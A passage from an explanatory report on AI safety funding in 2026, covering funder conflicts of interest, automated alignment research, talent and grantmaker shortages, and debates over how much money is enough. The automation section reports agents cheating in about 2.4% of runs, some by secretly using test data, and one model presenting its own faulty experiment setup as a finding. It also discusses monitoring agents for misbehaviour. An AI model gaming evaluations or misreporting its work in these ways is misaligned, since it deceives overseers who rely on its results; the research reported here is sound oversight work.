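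Coefficient's staff have answered such criticism by pointing to their own opinions and their grantees' behaviour. One senior member wrote, when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy, that leading AI companies were creating "enormous risks to humanity" and that grantees criticised those companies too rarely. He hoped several other funders of the same size would emerge, and accepted that some organisations do better with donors who have no ties to AI companies.

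New funders of that size may have even closer ties. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and its stake in the company is its main asset. A grantee whose research persuaded regulators to delay an OpenAI model would reduce the foundation's wealth. Similarly, a grantee of Anthropic's wholly owned fund who criticised Anthropic would reduce that funder's wealth.

### What would protect researchers

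The quickest protection an organisation can arrange is a reserve of cash or government bonds. The money should come from more than one donor, as the FTX case showed.

Multi-year grants can also reduce the risk, since a grant that runs to 2029 might outlast a crash in 2027, but only if the funder has already paid the money or set it aside in something other than AI shares. Newer arrangements offer less security. Lightcone Commons, for example, makes a grantee less dependent on any one funder, but it lets funders leave at any time and requires no advance commitment.

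Pooling money can reduce a company's influence over the research it funds. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, initially ran the AI Safety Fund for the companies and philanthropists who paid into it. The fund chose its latest grantees from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Those grantees had no obligation to any single company, but the fund seems to be winding down.

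Public money, such as UK AISI's planned budget, depends least on share prices, although ministers can cut it. But the institute's Alignment Project got some of its money from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and no second round is expected.

An endowment would give the most lasting independence, because the donor cannot take the capital back. It is also expensive: at a withdrawal rate of 4% a year, Redwood would need $875 million to cover $35 million of annual spending. The Resolution founders' idea of postdoc-like positions would be cheaper to endow. Funding 100 posts at $200,000 a year each would take $500 million, less than 0.5% of what Anthropic's founders have pledged. The trustees would have to sell any AI shares they received, or a crash in AI share prices would shrink the endowment along with everyone else's funding.

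## Will human researchers still be paid as AI does more of the research?

AI agents can now carry out some alignment research from start to finish for a few dollars an hour. In tests from 2026, they were still worse than experienced researchers at judging which projects are worth doing and how much a result proves. Human researchers' careers depend on how long that gap lasts and how much more research funders want once it becomes cheaper.

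### Agents that run their own projects

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2025 in which agents built test environments and monitored other models for misbehaviour. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents that were given whole projects. Five agents worked in parallel on one failure at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes and received a score. It then kept trying for up to 48 hours.

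The score for each test was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five tests. That mean is zero if any test shows no improvement. For all ten failures in the study, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

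For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The agents had a large advantage because they could learn from each attempt, while the researchers got no feedback. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it was. Chen and colleagues accept both points and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

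The agents were cheap. Running five of them for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, excluding chips, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

Giving the agents a researcher's idea to start from did not improve their results. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people were still pivotal when they worked with agents to create benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. The two findings are compatible because in the first experiment people had already chosen the failures and the tests, so the agents only had to raise a score.

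### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. The model being tested designed experiments but could not write code. A second model, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one H100 chip over at most five days.

The study used eight tasks from AI research and recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task under the same limits as the models, and the models were compared with the best expert attempt.

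Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, needing about 17 hours of chip time to match a result that took the expert 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is very uncertain. The leading models' compute efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

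None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. The human experts didn't invent any either, so this is only weak evidence that people are more original. The experts did seem better at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

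The tasks came with quick, reliable scores, which real research often lacks. When the scoring method was hidden on four tasks, the efficiency of two older models fell by at least half. The drop was not statistically significant, and the experts were not tested on the harder version.

### Work that is harder to check

Models do worse at choosing between whole projects. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so Fable may have been barely better than chance. The test also measures agreement with people, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would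 lose marks for disagreeing with them.

In October, Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's work by giving six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models met 65% of the requirements for employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, set a limit so low in a pilot experiment that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then treated those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Somebody has to catch mistakes like this before anyone can rely on the rest of the work.

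*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November none of six models met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. But Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, compared with 65% for its predecessor a month earlier. If the two rounds of testing are comparable, models could meet the employee standard soon.

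Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment is harder to automate than capabilities work. A capabilities researcher can train a model, test it and quickly see whether it improved. An alignment researcher cannot safely release a dangerous system to find out whether it misbehaves, so they must use indirect tests and judge how strong the resulting evidence is. AI agents that learn from human approval will also tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss.

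Agents built from the same model may also share blind spots. If two independent tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time, both will miss it 1% of the time. If the tests share a flaw, both could miss it 10% of the time.

This argument does not guarantee jobs for people, because part of it is that human judgement on these questions is systematically flawed. In the later stage of automation that Bowkis and colleagues describe, agents do most of the research and people evaluate it much as a funding body evaluates its grantees. That could require few people, judging by Hazell's estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide.

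### How much faster research has become

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and that AI assistance accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR relied on most heavily.

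If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. If compute grows at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so methods that improve two to three times as fast require four to nine times the labour.
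3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the required speed-up to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12x. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Tadepalli (2026) objects in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Counting that compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but compute for experiments is a different input. The objection also weakens Cotra's tenfold estimate, which assumes that compute did not grow faster than before.

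### From salaries to compute

Tadepalli's argument uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes both people and AI. The model shows why cheap labour increases the demand for compute:

| Labour | Compute for experiments | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | No change | 3.5 times |
| 10 times | 3 times | 5.8 times |
| 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |
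| No change | 10 times | 2.8 times |

Under this formula, a laboratory that spends its budget as effectively as possible puts 55% into labour and 45% into compute for experiments, whatever their prices. But if half the labour budget went to AI agents, which are themselves a computing cost, human salaries would fall to about 28% of the total.

Total spending on salaries could still grow even if salaries became a smaller share of the budget. If that share halved while the budget tripled, salary spending would rise by half. Coefficient Giving's commitments nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026, so recent growth could have offset a drop of that size.

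The costs in *TasteVal* show how far the shift could go on a single project. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, presumably most of it salary, while an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, all of it for chips and the use of AI models.

Funders and laboratories are already planning for more compute. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to consider larger compute budgets, and MATS's compute allowance is larger than its stipend. Resolution is planning for heavy automation, although its leader, Geoffrey Irving, co-wrote the paper with Bowkis on how such automation could go wrong.

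A researcher who directs agents also has to supervise them. Chen and colleagues made each agent describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results, so that people could check the work and the agent could not change its explanation afterwards. They still found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38, and some of those agents had secretly used test data. One person could inspect that many runs by hand, but only because automated monitors had already searched the rest.

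### What happens to junior posts

Bowkis and colleagues expect writing code and running experiments to be among the first tasks that agents take over. Newcomers have traditionally proved themselves by doing this work under a senior researcher. Epoch AI has already partly automated one basic task, making simple charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on its first try.

Trainees were still doing original research in 2026. *TASTE* and the study of automated alignment researchers both had lead authors in Anthropic's fellowship programme. But automation makes it more tempting to skip training people. A laboratory that pays for two years of mentoring may lose the researcher to a richer employer, while agents are useful immediately. If most laboratories chose agents over trainees, the field would eventually run short of people able to judge the agents' work.

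### Higher pay or fewer posts

Partial automation can make the remaining human work more valuable. If agents do 90% of the work on each project, one researcher can direct ten projects, and an employer who loses that researcher loses the judgement guiding all ten. This should push up pay for experienced researchers, and METR's salary offers did rise in 2026. The number of posts would stay the same only if funders wanted about ten times as many projects. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, but there may not be ten times as many.

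Forecasts of rapid automation leave little time for this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data. If the trend in that data continues, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

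Both forecasts extend a trend from one company, and most of the data come from capabilities work, where success is easier to measure. Alignment posts could last longer if AI's judgement improves more slowly than its other abilities. In *TASTE*, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of agents, which is some evidence for slower improvement. The rapid gains in *TasteVal* are evidence against it, at least for judgement about experiments with clear scores.

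### Choosing how to train

Coefficient Giving recommends quick ways into the field. It directs newcomers to BlueDot's courses and 80,000 Hours' AI resources, and people who want full-time work to the 80,000 Hours job board. It invites would-be founders to Project Tailwind, its scheme for starting ambitious AI safety organisations. One of its teams is planning for transformative AI within the next few years, but the others hedge across different timelines, and its head of AI grantmaking thinks most of the work is worth doing even if progress is slower.

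An individual cannot hedge so easily, especially when deciding whether to start a doctorate. A student who starts in 2026 will probably graduate at least two years after the date by which Todd thinks Anthropic's research could be almost fully automated. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, but if it is roughly right, the student would graduate too late to use the doctorate.

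However, much of a doctorate's value comes before graduation. Students can publish research along the way and leave if they find a better job. A funded place also provides several years of income, far more than a fellowship does. The risk of finishing too late matters most for programmes that begin with two years of coursework, and for applicants who would have to turn down a research job to enrol.

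## Is the funding enough?

In late 2026, there is enough money for experienced researchers with strong records to start laboratories, but many newcomers and the small funds that support them are still short of money. People disagree about whether the total is enough mostly because they compare it with different things. It is tiny compared with what AI companies spend, but it may be close to what funders can spend well this year.

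### What limits the field now

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving said that a lack of staff time was the main thing keeping it from having more impact, and that the field had more promising projects than people to work on them. Hiring grantmakers would ease the first shortage but would not by itself supply researchers.

Coefficient's AI grantmaking does not seem to be limited by money. In 2026 it raised its commitment to the charities that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion, according to EA Funds, which runs the Transformative AI Fund. Coefficient would probably not have done this if it could not afford its best AI grants.

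In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, wrote that he expected a new grantmaker there to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hired one fewer, he wrote, that money would usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient often ended recruitment rounds with fewer hires than it had planned. Hazell, who worked there until early 2026, regularly saw it reject or delay proposals that plausibly deserved funding, mostly because nobody had time to assess them.

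The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), could not reconcile this with what he knew. He named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. SFF's temporary evaluators spend a month or two on a round and give millions to groups like these. Alexander argued that if this approach works, Coefficient could do the same, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop.

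Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can lack money for several reasons. It may want other donors so that it depends less on Coefficient. It may have plans that would do some good, but less per dollar than Coefficient requires. It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, or be waiting for Coefficient to investigate a renewal. More grantmakers would shorten that wait, but would not help an organisation whose plans fall below Coefficient's standard, and would do little for one that wants to depend less on Coefficient.

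The size of the shortage also depends on how grantmakers work. One reader, Marcus Abramovitch, estimated that the field had about 1,400 people and 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. He thought this was a light load, since many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants. A Coefficient staff member replied that the relevant number was how many people could work in the field if somebody funded them.

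Coefficient increasingly decides which organisations should exist and then looks for founders. This takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications, and Coefficient closed an open call for proposals to make room for it. Part of the shortage therefore results from Coefficient choosing a method that it thinks produces better grants. Abramovitch concluded instead that if money is easier to find than projects, some grantmakers should run projects themselves.

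Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund until it closed in August 2026, doubts that evaluators' time is the main limit. He wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that the field most needs to get better at noticing important considerations that others underrate. He thinks full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop this skill, and his fund relied on people who spent most of their time doing research or running organisations. If he is right, good ideas about what to fund are scarcer than people to process applications.

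The evidence for a shortage of senior researchers is stronger. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews roughly three years of posts on hiring and finds plenty of young researchers but too few people to supervise them. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded that this shortage forces them to hire people who can already work independently. Research managers are especially hard to find, although a good one need not be an outstanding researcher. Senior operations staff are scarce too, and a laboratory without a head of operations may be unable to take on more researchers. The review found only anecdotal evidence of a shortage of founders.

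The field could recruit experienced people from elsewhere, but it has not made this easy. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people, with an average of 15 years' professional experience, who called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. They came from technology, law, policy and other professions, so the move may be different for a senior machine learning researcher.

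A lack of compute limits some projects, but a funder can buy compute much faster than it can train a senior researcher. Money alone isn't enough for work on unreleased models, which also requires permission from the company that developed them.

### How money can be plentiful and scarce at once

Coefficient's statement and unfunded applicants' complaints can both be true, partly because small grants take much more of a grantmaker's time per dollar than large ones. A grantmaker distributing $30 million a year in $25,000 grants would have to make 1,200 grants, or about five every working day. Two or three large grants would distribute the same amount.

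EA Funds says that whether a pilot project happens often depends on a first $25,000, and that many large funders don't make grants that small. Grants from its Transformative AI Fund are usually under $150,000. The fund started with about $1 million and says it could spend several times that. Adding 1% of what Coefficient committed in August 2026 would more than quadruple the starting amount.

Funders can make small grants quickly if they accept lighter checks. In July, Manifund listed BlueDot as having the equivalent of one full-time grantmaker, and BlueDot has made well over a thousand grants. Most are so small that a mistake costs little.

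People who need supervision face a different problem, which money solves more slowly. *Industrializing a small field*, published in August 2026, summarises Boyd Kane's argument that fellowships reject more than 95% of qualified applicants because the supply of mentors does not grow with demand. That figure is probably too high, since MATS rejected about 94% of all its applicants for summer 2026, including some who were not qualified. But Kane's explanation is plausible. If one experienced researcher can supervise three beginners, paying for 300 more beginners would occupy 100 experienced researchers, about one in six of the technical staff in McAleese's count.

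Kane proposes research bounties, which pay anyone who solves a stated problem. Researchers don't need a mentor to pursue a bounty, but someone still has to check the results, and the researchers must live on other income until the work succeeds.

| Career stage | What is scarce | Would more money help within a year? |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant for a first fellowship | Mentors | A little, if it frees experienced people to teach |
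| Former fellow seeking a first job | Posts that include supervision | Partly, but employers also need supervisors |
| Independent researcher or new project | Grants of roughly $25,000 to $150,000 | Yes |
| Experienced researcher with a job | Very little, because employers compete for them | Mainly through higher pay and more compute |
| Founder with a strong record | Senior colleagues | Only if it attracts people from outside the field |

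Poor communication makes the shortages look more contradictory than they are. An employer can truthfully say "we need more people" and still mislead most of those who read it. An anonymous reader of Muehlhauser's post complained that organisations advertise a lack of people, urge anyone in doubt to apply, reject nearly everyone and then blame a lack of funds. Muehlhauser said that Coefficient's generalist roles often suit recent graduates and named four colleagues as examples, but another reader pointed out that all four had studied at Harvard or Oxford.

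### The case that funding is far too low

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in May 2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. This is the best-known demand for a fixed safety share. Bengio and Hinton helped to invent the methods behind modern AI, and their co-authors included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

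They argued that companies were racing to build systems that could act on their own and might escape human control, while only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They thought preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early, and that more research had a good chance of making progress because researchers had done comparatively little work on many of the problems.

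OpenAI and Anthropic may spend about $86 billion on research and compute in 2026. To meet the target of one third, they would have to spend roughly $29 billion on safety. Their safety work may cost $1.3 billion, if it uses 1% of the budget in addition to salaries, so they would have to spend 22 times as much. If it already used 5%, they would still have to spend six times as much.

The target covers much more than alignment. Bengio and colleagues also wanted research on bias, tests for dangerous abilities and defences against AI-assisted attacks. A company could therefore get closer to a third by counting work it already does, including RLHF. The target would mean little without an agreed definition and an outside check.

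There are also too few researchers to absorb a sudden increase on this scale. If nine-tenths of the $29 billion paid for compute, the rest could still employ about 5,700 researchers at $500,000 each, or five to nine times the estimated technical workforce. Bengio and colleagues point out that alignment problems, unlike capabilities, can't be solved simply by using more computing power and bigger models, so a fixed share of a budget dominated by compute is an awkward target. These limits are a better reason to phase in the increase than to keep spending at its current level.

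They also suggested ways of paying for results, including prizes and advance market commitments. In an advance market commitment, a funder promises to buy a product that meets a stated standard if somebody develops it. The funder does not have to guess which team will succeed, which would help a field short of grantmakers. But alignment has few standards clear enough to write into such a promise.

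Geoffrey Irving bases his more recent warning on the state of the research. Resolution, which he leads, used the heading "Alignment is not on track" in its June 2026 launch announcement. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, an August interview, he said that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. People can usually still judge a model's work and correct its mistakes. But once models surpass human intelligence, they will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. Irving thinks the companies' alignment plans might still work then, but that nobody has compelling evidence they will.

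His argument is a strong reason to want more alignment research, but it does not show how much faster extra money would produce it. Resolution itself says a shortage of experienced researchers to found teams limits how fast funders can spend. Irving also has an interest in larger budgets. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the organisation expects to need more money later for compute, staff or both.

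The *Science* paper describes a much smaller field than today's. Coefficient alone expects to commit about six times as much in 2026 as it did in 2024. But the paper's target is a third of the companies' research budgets, which have grown at a similar rate, so the field is hardly any closer to reaching it.

### The case that money is arriving too fast

By March 2025, the technical safety team at what was then Open Philanthropy had looked for good projects it was missing. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker on the team, wrote that they were "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants they found, meaning projects that could start at once. He also agreed that the team had too few grantmakers, so he was not saying that the budget was right. His observation is still the best evidence for the view that the field is near its absorptive capacity, the amount of new money it can spend well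 in a given period.

Recent growth in funding strengthens the argument that there is already enough. Philanthropic and government commitments rose about 2.7-fold between 2025 and 2026. If the technical workforce grew by 27%, the money promised per person more than doubled. Some of it will buy compute or fund work in later years, but some will raise the pay of people who would have done the work anyway. New laboratories also recruit from existing ones, which can interrupt good research for projects that may be no better.

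Bad grants can cause harm as well as waste money. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when its grantmakers had more time to investigate than they do now. One reader of Muehlhauser's post called the grant "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight".

The remaining proposals may also be weaker than they look. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns of adverse selection, in which a grantmaker finds an unfunded project without knowing that other funders rejected it for good reasons. The guide still recommends hiring dozens more grantmakers. It discloses that Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder and used to employ the guide's author.

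Coefficient's experience since early 2025 suggests that the ceiling is not fixed. It has found or helped create enough projects to commit several times as much money, sometimes because it acted quickly. In one case it gave seed money to two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other offers. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient told 80,000 Hours that Coefficient would probably have lost them if it had decided more slowly.

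Higher spending does not prove that the projects were good. In June 2026 Hazell wrote that, as far as he could tell, funders were accepting less rigorous investigations than a year earlier. Coefficient's growth could therefore come from better opportunities, lower standards of proof or both. Most of the new grants are too recent to judge by their results.

The extra grants may be worth making even if average quality has fallen. EA Funds expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal. Suppose each grant costs $100,000 and a success is worth $10 million. If one grant in 20 succeeds, the average return is $500,000. If faster growth cuts the success rate to one in 30, the average return falls to about $333,000, which is still more than three times the cost. This reasoning fails if some grants do serious harm, because one very harmful grant could outweigh several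 successes.

### The case that the split matters more than the total

More funding achieves little if it goes to the wrong work. In October 2024 a critic found that 68% of Open Philanthropy's recorded technical grants that year had gone to evaluations and benchmarks. Evaluations can show that a model is dangerous, but making it safe takes other work. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* (2026), by a grantmaker, holds that an unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe. It therefore supports technical work ambitious enough that it might apply even to systems far more capable than people.

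Defenders of evaluations reply that governments cannot limit dangerous models without a way to recognise them. Bengio and colleagues list better tests among the research that needs money, and warn that current tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. A funder should pay for more evaluations if it expects governments to act on warnings, and for more alignment research if it expects companies to carry on regardless.

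The dispute between theory and experiment is similar. Resolution says that most safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) defends theory by arguing that testing can find faults but cannot establish that a whole class of faults is absent. It compares the problem to cryptography, where early designers patched their codes each time somebody broke them. Modern cryptographers define security precisely and prove that a system has it under stated assumptions, and some of their inventions have withstood decades of attack.

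Theorists have yet to show that this can work for large neural networks. Resolution acknowledges that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has so far changed how developers train the most advanced models. It hopes to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then move real training closer to those assumptions. It does not expect to prove guarantees for neural networks themselves. There is also no agreed definition of a system that does what people intend, whereas cryptographers can define a secret message exactly.

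Coefficient has already moved some way towards the theorists. Its largest AI safety grant went to Resolution in 2026, so a complaint about its 2024 grants does not describe its current funding well.

Critics also say that established groups get too much and newcomers too little. Their best example is MATS, which was some students' side project when Coefficient first gave it $250,000 in 2019. According to Hazell, the programme started with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now trains more than 100 people at a time. A funder that supported only proven organisations would have missed it. But people picked MATS as an example after it had succeeded, and nobody has published how many similar projects failed.

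A large organisation can spread the cost of security, and it may also develop ideas faster. Resolution argues that researchers in one building exchange ideas far more often than separate groups, which might do so every six months. If superintelligence is only a few years away, separate groups would have time for only a handful of exchanges.

More money would ease some of these disputes by letting funders support both theory and experiments, but it would not settle them because both kinds of work need the same experienced people.

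### The case that the money distorts research

Other critics object to who controls the money. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, published the day after Anthropic's flotation in November, Shultz (2026) attacks the movement's growing wealth. He argues that effective altruists believe they understand the future better than everyone else, and so feel entitled to decide where their money should go. He sees little difference between this and other wealthy people paying for their favourite causes. He cites Sam Bankman-Fried as proof of where such confidence can lead.

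Shultz writes about the movement's influence in general and does not say how much alignment research should cost. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of existing AI systems, argued more specifically in *Wired* in November 2022 that wealthy donors had pushed research towards speculative dangers from superintelligence while companies released products that were already harming people. Young researchers follow the available jobs, so a few rich donors can change what a whole field studies.

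This concern applies even if the donors are sincere, because a student who can choose between a paid fellowship on superintelligence and unpaid work on biased hiring software will often take the fellowship. Donors' investments in AI companies add a conflict of interest.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the choice between present and future harms "is not a question of either/or", since the two often have similar causes and remedies. Better methods for making a model follow instructions could reduce both discrimination now and loss of control later. The argument is weaker when applied to budgets. A grant for singular learning theory, which Resolution's researchers use to study how neural networks learn, is unlikely to help someone denied a loan by a faulty system.

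The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has tried to give critics of this kind some say. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes separate Main, Fairness and Freedom tracks, each with its own evaluators. The Fairness evaluators included Irene Solaiman and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. People with different priorities therefore make some of the decisions, but Jaan Tallinn funded all three tracks, which is the arrangement Shultz objects to.

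Gebru's criticism predates most of the funding. Her essay appeared in the month FTX collapsed, and Coefficient's budget alone has since grown several-fold. This growth makes the concern about donors' influence more pressing. It is harder to establish whether the money took resources away from work on present harms, because many of these donors might otherwise have given to global health or kept their wealth.

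### How the yardstick decides the answer

| Yardstick | Amount it implies for 2026 | Verdict on current funding |
|---|---|---|
| A third of OpenAI and Anthropic's research and compute | About $29 billion | Far too low |
| Safety institutions that other industries have | Perhaps $0.5 billion to start two dozen organisations | Within reach of existing funders |
| Value of the next grant | No fixed amount | Enough once the remaining proposals would do less good than other uses of the money |

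Setting the funding target as a share of capabilities spending makes sense to people who think that every advance in AI creates new safety problems. But the target then depends on chip prices and companies' ambitions. If OpenAI and Anthropic halved their research budgets because investors lost confidence, the target would fall by more than $14 billion, even though the same alignment problems would remain unsolved.

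Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* lists functions that other industries have and AI lacks, but does not compare budgets. Aviation has certification authorities and accident investigators, medicine has regulators for drug trials, and finance has independent auditors. Muehlhauser thinks the field needs dozens of new projects, such as a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised auditors. Starting 24 of them at $20 million each would cost $480 million, about a sixtieth of what the one-third target implies.

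That sum would pay only for the first few years. Drug companies pay for most trials of their own products because regulators will not approve a drug without them. If AI should follow medicine, the law should require AI companies to pay for much of the testing, and larger foundation grants would be a temporary substitute. But aviation regulators know a great deal about why aircraft crash, while nobody yet knows how to certify that a very capable model is aligned.

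Grantmakers usually prefer to estimate the value of the next grant. Coefficient aims for each dollar to do at least 2,000 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For a $100 million grant, that means benefits worth $200 billion. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, and value each life at $1 million, a low figure by the standards of American regulators. Preventing the catastrophe would be worth $8 quadrillion, so the grant would need to reduce its probability by:

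$200 billion ÷ $8 quadrillion = 1 in 40,000

A grantmaker should approve the grant if they think it would cut the risk by 1 in 10,000, and refuse it if they think the effect is 1 in a million. No experiment could show which estimate is right. 80,000 Hours reports that AI safety grantmakers seldom calculate like this and rely more on rules of thumb, gut feeling, colleagues and how similar grants turned out.

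A grant's value also depends on its timing. Coefficient thinks money is worth more to organisations now than in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. EA Funds cites Nan Ransohoff's view that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether the field is big enough to use the wealth it expects. A funder who expects slower progress in AI could reasonably save more of the budget for later, when there might be more senior researchers to hire.

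Shultz would reject the whole calculation. He calls putting a number on human lives for charity "unbecoming, alienating behavior". Critics who share his view would not accept a precise estimate by a donor's own staff as an answer to whether that donor should have so much influence.

### What funders are doing about the limits

Coefficient launched Project Tailwind in September 2026 to find people who would start ambitious AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three sizes of grant:

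| Stage | Amount | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed, to develop an idea and build a team | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months |
| Seed, to launch and grow | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months |
| Scale, for exceptional founders or proven organisations | $20 million to more than $200 million | No stated length |

Founders can pay themselves and their staff competitive salaries. They can also apply for the next stage early, for instance three months into a pre-seed grant. Individuals can apply for pre-seed money without a legal entity, so they can test an idea before building an institution. Coefficient also employs scouts and pays a bounty for successful referrals.

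The scheme responds to the shortage of founders, but it still takes up grantmakers' time. Coefficient does not expect to answer every submission, and it automatically filters out those its systems identify as AI-written. It especially hopes to attract staff from the leading AI companies. An engineer from a capabilities team would add an experienced person to the field, but the head of a company's alignment team already works in it and would mostly be changing employers.

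Larger grants and quicker approvals let each grantmaker direct more money. They are less helpful to people who need a small first grant, because even the smallest Tailwind award is larger than the Transformative AI Fund's usual grant.

New institutes could bring in senior people whom alignment laboratories wouldn't otherwise employ. An initial $10 million from Coefficient will help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, set up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. RESI, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is doing something similar with cryptographers. Its founders are Shafi Goldwasser, who co-invented a way of proving a statement without revealing anything else; Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a fellow cryptographer; and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety systems team. RESI plans working groups that may also include economists and lawyers, and will use AI to test definitions and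 check proofs. The senior people joining these institutes already know how to supervise young researchers, but most will have to learn which alignment problems matter.

Other funders are trying to make decisions with fewer full-time grantmakers. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues for giving budgets to people with specialist knowledge and increasing the budgets of those who choose well. Regranting is easier to expand than a foundation's staff, but it brings back the risks of favouritism that followed the FTX Future Fund's regranting.

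Lightcone Commons uses a method that SFF developed. Evaluators rank the projects, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. When several donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Several donors can therefore rely on one evaluator's work instead of each investigating the project themselves. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers chose to distribute up to three-quarters of their remaining money through Lightcone Commons and, with permission, transferred almost all of their pending applications to it.
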